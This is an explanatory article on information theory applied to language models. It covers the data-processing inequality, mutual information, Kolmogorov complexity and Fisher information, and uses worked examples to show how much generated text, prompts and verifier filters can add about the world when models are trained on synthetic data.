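# Information-theoretic limits on what generated text can add beyond its generator

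## Mutual information and the data-processing inequality

The data-processing inequality is a theorem in information theory, the branch of mathematics that Claude Shannon founded in 1948 and that measures information in bits. By this theorem, processing data cannot increase the information the data carry about their source, whether the processing is deterministic or partly random. For example, a photocopy of a contract may lose a clause to a smudge, but it will not contain a clause that the original lacked.

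The data-processing inequality applies to a language model because the model computes text from stored numbers and a prompt. It implies that text sampled from the model carries no information about the world beyond what the model and its other inputs already contained. People who argue about this generally accept the theorem but disagree about what counts as an input, whether Shannon's measure suits a reader with limited computing power, and what follows for training models on text that models wrote.

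### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain something is before anyone looks. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a two-headed coin has 0. Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Elements of Information Theory*, tie the formula to a guessing game. Suppose a colleague orders soup half the time, pasta a quarter of the time, and fish or salad an eighth of the time each. Someone who asks "soup?", then "pasta?", then "fish?" needs 1.75 questions on average to find out the order, and 1.75 bits is also its entropy. (The match isn't always exact, but the best questioner never needs as much as one question more than the entropy, on average.)

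Mutual information is the amount of entropy that an observation removes:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only when X and Y are independent. It is also symmetric, so Y carries as many bits about X as X does about Y.

The words "on average" matter in that definition because a single observation can increase uncertainty. An example, with probabilities borrowed from Cover and Thomas, is the warning light in cars that come into a garage. One car in eight has a fault. The light is off in three cars out of four, all of them sound, and half of the cars with the light on have the fault. Before looking at the light, the mechanic's uncertainty about a car is 0.544 bits. It drops to zero if the light is off but rises to one bit if the light is on. The average over both cases is 0.25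 bits, so the light carries about 0.29 bits of information about the fault. Similarly, a particular piece of evidence in court may increase uncertainty, though evidence reduces it on average.

### Conditional information and Markov chains

Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), is the number of bits that Y adds about X for someone who already knows Z. It can be larger or smaller than I(X;Y).

Conditioning on a third variable can increase the mutual information between two others. Suppose a staircase lamp has one switch at the bottom of the stairs and another at the top, and flipping either one changes the lamp. If both switches are in random positions, the lamp alone gives no information about the downstairs switch. But someone who can also see the upstairs switch can work out the downstairs one exactly, so the lamp gives that person one full bit of information. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023)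 give the same example in *Information Theory*, with random bits in place of switches. Conditioning can also reduce mutual information. For example, a second copy of this morning's newspaper adds nothing for someone who has read the first.

Information from several sources adds up by the chain rule. What Y and Z together carry about X is what Y carries, plus what Z adds for someone who has Y:

I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

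The last tool is the Markov chain. The whispering game is an example. One child whispers a word, X, a second child hears Y and passes it on, and a third child hears Z. If the third child listens only to the second, then once you know Y, also knowing X doesn't help you predict Z. Mathematicians write this as X → Y → Z, which is equivalent to I(X;Z|Y) = 0. In the course slides *Lecture 4*, Xie says the best definition of a Markov chain is that past and future are independent given the present.

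If the third child overhears the first, the three words no longer form a chain, and the results below do not apply to them. The arrows show dependence but not causation, since X → Y → Z holds exactly when Z → Y → X does, as Polyanskiy and Wu point out.

### The inequality and its proof

If X → Y → Z is a Markov chain, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

The proof takes a few lines. The chain rule works in either order, so there are two ways to expand what Y and Z together carry about X:

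I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

In a Markov chain the term I(X;Z|Y) is zero. Setting the two right-hand sides equal leaves

I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

Conditional mutual information is never negative, so I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y).

The inequality holds however Z is produced from Y. The process could be a lookup table or a neural network of any size, it could draw random numbers, and it could run for any length of time. Because the theorem doesn't account for the amount of computation, some researchers prefer other measures of information for readers with limited computing power.

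The proof also gives the exact loss, I(X;Y|Z), which is the information about X that the original data Y would still add for someone who had read only the processed version Z. When this term is zero, the two sides of the inequality are equal and the processing has lost no information about X.

The data-processing inequality can hold with equality even when processing discards some of the data. Suppose someone tosses a bent coin ten times to estimate its bias and gets seven heads. Given seven heads, all 120 possible orders are equally likely whatever the coin's bias. The order therefore adds no information about the bias, and the number of heads keeps all the information about it in the full list of tosses. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. Xie presents the theorem as discouraging, because processing tends to lose information, and then as encouraging, because one can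 sometimes discard much of the data without losing relevant information.

### A coin, a record and a text

Let W be the result of a fair coin toss, representing some fact about the world. A clerk watches the toss and writes the result in a record, D, which is correct 90% of the time whether the coin lands heads or tails. A program reads the record, without access to the coin, and writes a text, T, which copies the record correctly 90% of the time.

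For a fair coin copied with error rate e, the mutual information is 1 − h(e), where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. Since h(0.1) is about 0.47, a record with a 10% error rate carries I(W;D) ≈ 0.53 bits about the toss. It carries so much less than one bit because a reader cannot tell which entries are wrong.

The text agrees with the coin if both copying steps went right (probability 0.81) or if both went wrong and the errors cancelled (probability 0.01). So it matches the toss 82% of the time, and I(W;T) = 1 − h(0.18) ≈ 0.32 bits. The 0.21 bits lost in the second copying step are I(W;D|T), the information about the toss that a reader of the text would gain by also reading the record. Polyanskiy and Wu give a sharper form of the inequality for this kind of noise, in which a copying step with error rate e passes on at most a fraction (1 − 2e)² of the information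 that reaches it. Here e = 0.1, so the text can keep at most 64% of the record's information about the toss, and it keeps about 60%.

Suppose the program writes a thousand texts from the same record, with independent errors. A reader who takes the majority will almost certainly recover the record, and so gets very nearly the full 0.53 bits. More copies don't help after that, because the clerk's record is wrong about the coin one time in ten, and so the reader is too. If a second clerk also watched the toss and kept a separate record with the same error rate, the two records together would carry about 0.74 bits.

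### Unpredictability, information and truth

The coin example distinguishes three easily confused properties of a text: how unpredictable it is, how much it tells a reader about the world, and whether it is true. Each row below is a way of producing a text about the toss W.

| Text | Unpredictability, H(T) | Information about the toss, I(W;T) | How often it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the record | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 90% |
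| Copy of the record with 10% errors | 1 bit | 0.32 bits | 82% |
| The opposite of the record | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 10% |
| The result of tossing another coin | 1 bit | 0 bits | 50% |
| Always "heads" | 0 bits | 0 bits | 50% |
| Always "heads or tails" | 0 bits | 0 bits | 100% |

The other coin's result is just as hard to predict as the exact copy, but it carries no information about W. Unpredictability and information can differ in longer texts too. Cover and Thomas prove that entropy is highest when all outcomes are equally likely, so the least predictable page is one whose letters come from rolls of a fair 27-sided die, and that page carries no information about anything else. High entropy therefore doesn't guarantee that a text carries any information about W. It only sets an upper limit, since I(W;T) can never exceed H(T), which is zero for a text that always comes out the same.

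Weaver warned readers of Shannon's theory not to confuse information with meaning, because a message full of meaning and pure nonsense can contain equal amounts of information (*Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*). His warning applies to entropy, the first column of numbers. Mutual information with a stated W is narrower, and nonsense produced without regard to W has zero mutual information with it.

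Mutual information doesn't measure truth either. The third text in the table is false nine times in ten, yet it carries as much information as a faithful copy, because a reader who knows about the reversal can undo it, though one who doesn't will be badly misled. The measure assumes an ideal reader who knows every probability involved and draws every inference correctly. It also requires a W that could have turned out differently, which is why "heads or tails" can be true every time and carry no information.

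### How a language model is trained and sampled

A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It computes these probabilities using its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion weights, and its developers trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026).

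Pretraining, the first and longest stage, repeatedly adjusts a model's weights on a very large body of text so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. This process stores facts in the weights. If a model gives a high probability to "Virginia Woolf" after "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", its weights contain information about the world as well as about English. Further training follows, for instance on hundreds of thousands of questions and instructions with good answers. A prompt, the text that a user supplies, works by the same mechanism, because an answer is a probable continuation of a question.

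Software generates text by sampling from the model's probabilities. After "So long and thanks for", the model in Jurafsky and Martin's illustration gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.44 selects "all", one between 0.44 and 0.77 selects "the", and so on. The software then adds the chosen word to the text and runs the model again. It computes the random numbers from a starting value, the seed, which has no connection with the subject of the text. In principle, the same weights, prompt, settings and seed always produce the same output.

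One of those settings is the temperature. The model first computes a score s(w) for each token w, and the course slides *Large Language Models* give the rule that turns scores into probabilities at temperature τ:

P(w) = exp(s(w)/τ) / Σ exp(s(w′)/τ)

The sum runs over all tokens w′. A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and a high one spreads it more evenly. If the four words above are the only candidates and their probabilities hold at τ = 1, halving the temperature raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.58 and reduces the entropy of the next word from 1.75 bits to 1.35. Doubling the temperature instead lowers the probability of "all" to 0.35 and increases the entropy to 1.93 bits.

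In the slides, always taking the most probable token after "The city of Paris is" yields "the capital of France", while drawing from the whole distribution yields "accordion Tuesday gravel". Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Text Generation*, report more generally that peaked distributions give repetitive text and flat ones give incoherent text. Their sample from Mistral-7B at τ = 3 starts with a professor on a cell phone and stops making sense in the second sentence, which runs together Russian, "half a planet west" and an hour in Moscow. The sample is highly unpredictable, like the text the other coin produced in the table.

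A generator is a model whose weights stay fixed while someone samples from it, and the samples are generated text. Training on generated text is ordinary training with different material. Developers sample a batch and usually pass it through a filter, which is any procedure that decides which texts to keep, correct or reward. They then adjust the weights of the same model or another one to make the surviving texts more probable, which produces a new generator.

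If the prompts and the filter add no new information about the world, the steps form a Markov chain: world → training data → weights → generated text → new weights. Researchers call this a closed loop. A prompt from someone who knows things the model doesn't, or a filter that checks texts against outside evidence, creates a second path from the world to the new weights.

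## The view that generated text adds nothing about the world

On the strictest view, generated text carries no information about the world beyond what the generator and its other inputs already held. A million generated pages may summarize those inputs well, but they add no new observations. This view follows from the data-processing inequality. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, who criticize the view, propose another measure of information in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), partly because the inequality appears to suggest that synthetic data (data that a program has generated) add no value.

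### From the world to the text

The argument needs seven variables:

- W, some fact about the world that a reader is unsure of
- D, the training data, including any ratings and model answers that people supplied
- θ, the generator's weights
- P, the prompt, including retrieved documents and the results of any tools
- S, the filter's record: the candidate texts it examined and its verdict on each
- R, the seed that supplies the random numbers
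- T, the text that comes out

Training computes the weights θ from data D about the world W, so W → D → θ is a Markov chain and I(W;θ) ≤ I(W;D). The weights therefore cannot contain more information about the world than the training data does.

Sampling then computes T from the weights, the prompt, the filter's record and the seed. Those four together determine the text, so W → (θ,P,S,R) → T is a Markov chain too:

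I(W;T) ≤ I(W;θ,P,S,R)

The chain rule separates the seed from the rest:

I(W;θ,P,S,R) = I(W;θ,P,S) + I(W;R|θ,P,S)

If the seed has no connection with W, the last term is zero, which leaves the ceiling:

I(W;T) ≤ I(W;θ,P,S)

Splitting the right-hand side once more shows where the information can come from:

I(W;θ,P,S) = I(W;θ) + I(W;P,S|θ) ≤ I(W;D) + I(W;P,S|θ)

Anything a reader can learn about the world from generated text came from the training data or from what the prompt and the filter add for someone who already has the weights. In a closed loop, the prompt and the filter add nothing, so the training data alone limit what the reader can learn.

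The derivation assumes that the list of inputs is complete, so the inequality does not limit a text that has an unlisted input. If a model looks up this morning's weather forecast while it writes, the forecast has to count as part of P, and any corrections an editor makes afterwards have to count as part of S.

This view also assumes that the seed is unrelated to W. That is nearly always true, but some software takes its seed from the computer's clock, so its output carries a little information about the time of day.

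S is defined as a record of both texts and verdicts because the verdicts alone can leave out information that the filter supplies. Suppose a generator that knows nothing about a coin toss guesses "heads" or "tails" at random, and a filter that has seen the coin marks the guess right or wrong. Neither the guess nor the mark alone gives any information about the coin, but together they reveal the result. If S contained only the marks, I(W;θ,P,S) would be zero, yet the filter could flip each wrong guess and always print the right answer. When S also contains the guesses, the seed adds no further information, and the inequality holds.

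Generated text "adds nothing" in the literal sense that it gives zero bits about the world, I(W;T|θ,P,S) = 0, to someone who already has the weights, the prompt and the filter's record, and can work out everything that follows from them. Almost no reader is in that position. A pupil who asks a model how vaccines work may learn a great deal from the answer, because the pupil has not read the training data. The view is only that everything the answer contains about vaccines was already in the inputs.

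### What the seed contributes

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and its weights give "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.3. The random seed determines which answer the model produces. The probabilities may well carry information about Australia that the model learned in training, but the seed's selection of one word adds no further information about Australia. For anyone who knows the weights and the prompt, the text is unpredictable only because the seed is unknown.

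A program that starts from a 32-bit seed can produce at most 2³², or about 4.3 billion, different outputs from the same weights and prompt. If it writes a million pages from one seed, the pages together have at most 32 bits of entropy for someone who has the weights and the prompt, and none of those bits is about the world.

Asking the same question repeatedly helps a reader who doesn't have the weights. A single answer of "Sydney" is misleading because it doesn't show the 70–30 split, which a thousand answers would. Each extra sample adds information about W or leaves the total unchanged, and the total approaches the information in the model's output probabilities for that prompt. Other prompts can reveal other information in the weights, but the total cannot exceed I(W;θ,P,S), however many samples the reader draws.

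### A hundred real flips and a million generated ones

Suppose a student tosses a possibly bent coin 100 times and gets 60 heads. The student then fits a simple generator to the result, a program that prints "heads" with probability 0.6, and has it print a million flips. Those flips give no information about the coin's bias beyond what the 100 real tosses gave.

The standard error of an estimate is the typical distance between it and the truth. For n independent tosses of a coin with bias b, it is √(b(1−b)/n), or about 0.049 for 100 tosses and a bias near 0.6. An analyst who treats the million generated flips as tosses of the coin will set n = 1,000,000 and report a standard error of 0.0005.

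| Generated flips | Standard error the analyst reports | Actual standard error for the coin's bias |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.049 | 0.069 |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.051 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.049 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.049 |

The actual error has two parts. The result of the student's 100 tosses may differ from the coin's true bias, and the result of the generated flips may differ from 0.6. Generating more flips shrinks only the second part. A million generated flips give a very precise estimate of the 0.6 in the student's program, but no more information about the coin than the first 100 tosses gave.

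The mistake matters if the analyst wants to know whether the coin is fair. By the analyst's figures, a bias of 0.5 is about 200 standard errors from the estimate, which would rule out a fair coin. In fact it is about two standard errors away, and a fair coin gives 60 or more heads in 100 tosses about one time in 35.

In the same example, if every bias from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand, the 100 tosses carry about 2.7 bits of information about the bias, and a million real tosses would carry about 9.4. Printing "heads" with probability 0.6 is equivalent to picking one of the student's 100 recorded tosses at random, so the first generated flip carries as much information about the coin as one real toss, 0.28 bits. Later flips add less and less because they increasingly repeat tosses the program has already drawn. The million generated flips together carry almost exactly the 2.7 bits in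 the original record.

An analyst who knew how the flips were produced could correct the error. With m generated flips from a program fitted to n real ones, the analyst would multiply the reported figure by √(1 + m/n), here about 100. More complicated generators are harder to correct for. In *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, Decruyenaere, Decruyenaere and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when analysts treat synthetic tabular data as real observations. With deep generative models, they still underestimated the standard error after applying a correction factor from earlier work, partly because estimates from such models converge more slowly. According to *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026), most existing methods still ignore the uncertainty that the generating step introduces.

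### Fisher information and the bootstrap

Statisticians make a version of this argument using Fisher information, written J here, which measures how sharply the probability of the data changes when an unknown parameter changes. In large samples, the smallest possible standard error of an estimate is roughly 1/√J. For n tosses of a coin, J = n/(b(1−b)). With 100 tosses and b = 0.6, J is about 417, which gives the familiar standard error of 1/√417, or about 0.049.

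Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026), in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, prove that adding generated data to the original data leaves J exactly where it was. Let X be the original data, G the generated data and b the unknown parameter. The probability of seeing both is

p(X,G; b) = p(X; b) · q(G|X)

The second factor doesn't contain b, because the generator has access only to X. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the term without b disappears on differentiating with respect to b. Since Fisher information is minus the expected second derivative of that logarithm,

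J(X,G) = J(X)

A second theorem covers someone who receives only the generated data. Fisher information also has a chain rule, J(X,G) = J(G) + J(X|G), and J(X|G) cannot be negative. The same steps that prove the data-processing inequality then show that J(G) ≤ J(X).

Dale and colleagues' main example is the bootstrap, a standard technique in which an analyst draws new samples, with replacement, from the existing data. The student's program is a bootstrap of the 100 tosses. Analysts use the technique to find out how much an estimate would vary from one sample to another. Ten thousand resamples give a steadier estimate of the standard error than a hundred do, but they don't reduce the standard error itself. They argue that the same limit applies to generated data in general.

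Generated data are harder to analyze correctly when they come from somebody else. A generator that ignored its training data would supply no information. A recipient who doesn't know how the generator depends on real observations, or how many there were, cannot calculate a correct standard error. The real observations may also overlap with the recipient's own. Dale and colleagues describe a hospital that supplements its local records with synthetic records from a shared repository. If the repository built its generator partly from that hospital's patients, the analyst counts those patients twice.

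In the Bayesian version, someone who has seen the 100 tosses holds a probability distribution over the coin's chance of heads. If they draw imaginary tosses from that distribution and update on them, their belief stays, on average, exactly where it started. If they forget that the tosses are imaginary and keep adding more, the imaginary tosses eventually outweigh the real ones, and the belief converges on whatever chance of heads the generator used.

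These results concern inference about an unknown quantity, and Dale and colleagues exclude prediction from their argument. Generated examples can also encode what an analyst already knows. For example, an analyst who knows that rotation doesn't change what a picture shows can train an image classifier to reflect this by adding rotated copies of photographs to its training set. Even without such knowledge, padding a small sample with generated examples can sometimes reduce prediction error, much as shrinking a noisy estimate towards a sensible guess does.

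### The version for single strings

Mutual information is an average over all possible outcomes, and some readers will object that they have a single text and no probabilities. Algorithmic information theory, which Andrei Kolmogorov and others founded in the 1960s, deals with individual strings. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity because a short loop can print it. Most strings can't be printed by any program much shorter than themselves.

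Finzi and colleagues state the counterpart of the data-processing inequality. For any computable transformation f,

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

The proof constructs a program that prints f(x). It combines the shortest program for x, the shortest program for f, and a few instructions for running the second on the output of the first. Those instructions take c bits, where c depends on the programming language but not on x. For a language model, x consists of the weights, the prompt, the filter's record and the seed, and f is the sampling software. However long the output is, its complexity cannot exceed the sum of the complexities of x and f by more than c bits.

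The student's coin program shows that a long output can have low complexity. A million independent random flips, 60% of them heads, would almost certainly have a complexity of about 971,000 bits. But if the program computes its random numbers from a 32-bit seed, the code, the number 0.6, the count of flips and the seed are enough to describe its output, and they would all fit on a page or so.

This inequality counts everything in a string, noise included, so a long and truly random seed would increase the limit. A claim about the world needs a measure of what two strings share. Leonid Levin's measure is

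I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y)

which is the number of bits saved by describing x and y together instead of separately. A novel and its translation share a great deal, while two unrelated random strings share almost nothing. Levin stated in 1974 that no algorithm A can increase the shared information by more than a constant:

I(A(x):y) ≤ I(x:y) + c

Here c depends on the algorithm but not on the strings. If y is a full description of some part of the world and x is the generator's inputs, a generated text shares no more information with y than x does, give or take c. Levin (2026) gives the intuition in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, first printed in 1984: "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime!"

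Whether the inequality holds depends on the definition of information. Kolmogorov's original 1965 measure was K(x) − K(x|y), where K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y. *Forbidden Information* points out that the inequality is false for this measure even when A only cuts off half of x.

Random choices need a separate statement, since a single random draw might happen to match the world. Vereshchagin (2019), in *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974*, sets out a bound for strings z drawn from a distribution that an algorithm computes from x:

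average of 2^I(⟨x,z⟩:y) ≤ 2^(I(x:y)+c)

Here ⟨x,z⟩ is the two strings taken together. This setup describes sampling from a language model quite exactly, with the weights and prompt as x and the generated text as z. Because the average is over powers of two, the chance that a draw adds k bits or more, beyond the constant, is at most 2⁻ᵏ. For k = 20, that is at most about one draw in a million.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim apply both theorems to language models in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026). They add that both theorems still apply to a learning method that favours short explanations, though such a method may let a learner with finite resources access more of the available information.

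### How much the weights can hold

The ceiling, I(W;θ), cannot exceed the entropy of the weights, so a parameter stored in 16 bits can contribute at most 16 bits. Experiments suggest that training achieves much less.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on sequences of 64 tokens, choosing each token at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704 bits, and no sequence helps to predict another. If a trained model assigns a training sequence probability p, a compression program using the model can encode the sequence in log₂(1/p) bits. If that is fewer than 704 bits, the saving must come from information about that sequence in the weights. As the number of training sequences grew, the total saving rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

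Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average amount stored per weight only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra digits stored nothing. Morris and colleagues call their figure a lower bound on capacity because training may not find the best weights.

Later measurements range from under 1 bit to about 4:

- Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, used the same method on a model with 2.2 million parameters. They measured 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps and 3.95 after 256,000, so the length of training matters. LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers add to a frozen model, stored 2 to 3.4 bits per parameter.
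- Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained one-layer models until they could recall every one of up to 49,920 random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France". On the larger sets of facts the models stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter.
- The experiments in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels and gave about 0.8 bits.

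The number of bits stored per parameter also depends on which parameters one counts. In the largest model that Basareh and colleagues trained, 99% of the parameters were in a table with one row for each name. Without the table, the remaining parameters would appear to store about 150 bits each, far more than their digits could hold.

If models store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, the 2.8 trillion parameters of Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi-K3.1-Pro would hold between 0.7 and 1.4 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B would hold about a tenth of a bit for each of its 15 trillion training tokens. Both figures are extrapolations, since Morris and colleagues measured capacity on models of at most 20 million parameters. They also overstate how much the models can store about the world, because the same weights have to store grammar, style and everything else the model uses.

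Something like the ceiling appears when a model writes quiz questions. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to write candidate factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. About 82% of them belonged to the two easiest levels, whatever difficulty the prompt had asked for. Li had to take facts for the harder levels from outside sources such as Wikidata, a public database. Li's explanation is that a generator can produce only facts it knows. The result fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because a model might know many obscure facts and still tend to write about famous ones.

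### A corpus made wholly of generated text

The derivation also covers a corpus made up entirely of generated text, perhaps from many generators, some of them trained on the output of others, if θ stands for the weights of all the generators together. However long the corpus is, its information about the world comes from the human text and other observations used to train the first generators, plus whatever the prompts and filters added along the way.

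Text from two generators trained on different material can contain more information than either generator's weights. A model can therefore learn facts from another model's output that were missing from its own training data, though those facts still came from somebody's observations. Information can also be lost each time a model generates text or trains on it, and repeated training on generated text can lead to model collapse.

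In practice, readers can make a mistake similar to the analyst's. Suppose one encyclopedia misstates the population of a small town, and a generator trained on it writes a thousand articles that repeat the figure. A reader who sees that the articles agree may think the figure is well supported, but like the thousand copies of the clerk's record, they all go back to one source. Agreement between models from different companies is also weaker evidence than it looks if the models were trained on the same web pages.

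### Sentences that are true by luck

One objection is that a generator can write something true that none of its inputs contained. Suppose a safe has a four-digit combination, and a program with no information about it prints "The combination is 4831." The sentence has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being true. If it is true, then according to the objection, the program has produced new information about the world.

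The sentence may be true, but it isn't yet evidence. A text is evidence for a claim only if it was more likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. This program was equally likely to print 4831 whatever the combination was, so reading the sentence gives no reason to change one's mind about the combination. Printing more doesn't help either. A list of all 10,000 combinations includes the right one, but it is useless to someone who can't try them.

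The objection is partly right about single strings. When the lucky sentence is true, it shares about 13.3 bits with the world, since log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3. Vereshchagin's bound allows for this, and the chance of such a draw is one in 10,000, or about 2^−13.3. But the reader cannot distinguish the lucky page from the 9,999 others that the program was equally likely to print.

Trying the number on the safe would show whether it is correct. If the safe opens at 4831, the burglar has gained 13.3 bits about the combination from the lock. Similarly, somebody has to test a generated guess about a drug or a bridge design to find out whether it is right.

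## The view that prompts and filters bring in new information

Many pipelines that train models on generated text also take in information from outside the generator. A proof checker rejects faulty proofs, a programmer corrects generated code, or a user pastes in a letter that no model has seen before. People who stress these inputs accept the data-processing inequality, but they argue that each extra input raises the limit on how much information the resulting text can contain, so the theorem does not rule out learning something new from it.

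### Open and closed loops

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, turn this into a test of whether generated text can improve a model. Let X be whatever the task depends on, D the data, Z the weights after training, and S an external signal such as a proof checker's verdicts. If X can affect the weights only through the data and the signal, the data-processing inequality gives I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D,S). The chain rule then splits the right-hand side:

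I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D) + I(X;S|D)

The last term is the information the signal adds for someone who already has the data. Li and colleagues call a pipeline information-open if this term is greater than zero. An information-closed pipeline, or closed loop, has no such signal, so the data alone set the limit.

Developers often repeat the process, so there is also a version for each round. If Z_t stands for the weights after round t, then

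I(X;Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X;Z_t) + I(X;S|Z_t)

In a closed loop the last term is zero, so the model's information about the task cannot increase. Li and colleagues describe model collapse as the predicted outcome, but the inequality alone doesn't predict it, because it also allows the information to stay constant. They acknowledge that the losses come from finite samples and imperfect training.

A signal counts as external only if it affects which texts are kept or how much weight they get, and the model's own output distribution does not determine it. A program's tests meet both conditions, and so does a fixed rubric with a fixed judge. A judge that keeps retraining on its own verdicts does not, and Li and colleagues observed one that drifted until it rejected nearly everything.

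Training can use the signal in more than one way. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model answers a question several times and then trains only on the answers that pass a check. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the result of the check determines the size and direction of each update, so passing answers become more probable and failing ones less. Both methods randomly sample candidate answers from the model and use the signal to add information about which ones are good.

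As with the ceiling for generated text, S has to include both the filter's verdicts and the texts it examined. Otherwise I(X;S|D) could be zero even when the pipeline is open.

An open pipeline can still teach the wrong thing. Li and colleagues trained a judge to recognize correct solutions, using correct examples from one family of models and incorrect ones from another. The correct examples happened to be longer, and the judge learned to reward length and style. Its accuracy began to rise again only after they rebalanced the sources.

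Finally, a fixed filter can stop adding information. Once the weights contain everything its verdicts could provide, I(X;S|Z_t) is zero and the loop is effectively closed again. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyzes repeated retraining and finds that it converges on the information in the verifier, including its biases.

### Filtering as rejection sampling

Rejection sampling, a standard technique in statistics, shows how a filter can turn one kind of text into another. Let q(x) be the probability that the generator writes text x, and p(x) the probability that x would have in the target, the distribution one would like the texts to follow. Choose a number c at least as large as p(x)/q(x) for every x, and keep each text with probability

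p(x) / (c·q(x))

The chance that the generator writes x and the filter keeps it is then p(x)/c. This is proportional to p(x), so the texts the filter keeps follow the target exactly. On average, it keeps one text in c.

For example, suppose a generator trained on a seaside town's weather reports writes "sun" 80% of the time, "rain" 19% and "snow" 1%. In a mountain village the proportions are 50%, 30% and 20%. The largest ratio is for snow, 0.2/0.01, so c = 20. The filter keeps every snow report, about 8% of the rain reports and about 3% of the sun reports. Overall it keeps one report in 20, and the reports it keeps have the village's proportions.

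This procedure can produce unlimited mountain reports. But the filter needs the village's proportions, which somebody had to learn by observing the weather there. Even a million reports that pass the filter contain no more information about that weather than the proportions do.

The method works only if the generator covers the target, meaning that it sometimes writes every kind of text the target contains. If it never writes "hail", no filter can make hail reports appear. If it writes "snow" once in a million reports, the filter has to discard 199,999 reports out of every 200,000. Some predictions follow about training on filtered text:

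- If the generator is too weak, even a perfect filter won't help much, because good texts will be too rare.
- With the same generator, a better filter should produce a better model.
- Filtering should matter less as the generator gets closer to the target.
- Keeping texts according to the ratio p(x)/q(x) should work better than keeping everything acceptable, which preserves the generator's own habits.

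The account also suggests that filtering will work best for programs and formal proofs, where a computer can test each candidate.

There is good evidence that a generator can be too weak to learn much from a checker. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took copies of the model OLMo-2 from different points in its pretraining and gave each 500 steps of reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems, using the same checker to reward correct answers. A copy that had trained on 34 billion tokens gained 0.4 percentage points on average. A copy that had trained on 3,896 billion tokens began with only 2.5% of its answers correct and gained 79.5 points.

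Coverage may not be the whole explanation, since models can also learn different amounts from the same texts. Mao and colleagues trained two later copies on identical answers with identical random rewards, and one improved more than the other.

### Bits in a choice or a verdict

Choosing one text out of N conveys at most log₂ N bits, because the choice has only N possible outcomes. Gwern's essay *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* gives the example of a person who picks one of 1,024 GPT-3 samples. The choice adds at most 10 bits, or none if the person picks at random.

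A reader who sees only the winning text gets slightly less. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives a limit on how far picking the best of n samples can move the output distribution:

ln n − (n−1)/n

The limit is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and for n = 1,024 it is about 8.6 bits. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The blog post *Feeding a Model on its Own Outputs* uses the same divergence to measure how much any side information adds. On average, the divergence between the model's output distributions with and without the side information equals the mutual information between the output and the side information.

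These limits apply to information, not quality. Mao and colleagues point out that a single bit is enough to choose between a perfect candidate and a poor one.

A yes-or-no verdict conveys at most one bit on average, reaching that limit only when both answers are equally likely. If a model passes a test 1% of the time, each verdict carries an average of 0.08 bits. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares this with pretraining. An attempt at a hard problem may take more than 10,000 tokens and yields at most one bit, while ordinary text offers about three bits per token late in pretraining. Both figures are upper limits on what a model learns.

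### Guessing a 20-bit password

Suppose a server holds a password of 20 random binary digits, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible passwords. A program with no information about the password submits guesses, and the server answers yes or no to each one.

A yes to the first guess would give the program all 20 bits, while a no would rule out one possibility in about a million and give 0.0000014 bits. Since a yes is so unlikely, the answer gives only 0.00002 bits on average.

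If the program never repeats a guess, it needs about half a million answers on average. Its progress is very uneven. Halfway through the list, it has either found the password or ruled out half the possibilities, and ruling out half gives it only one bit. By the end it always has 20 bits, all from the server.

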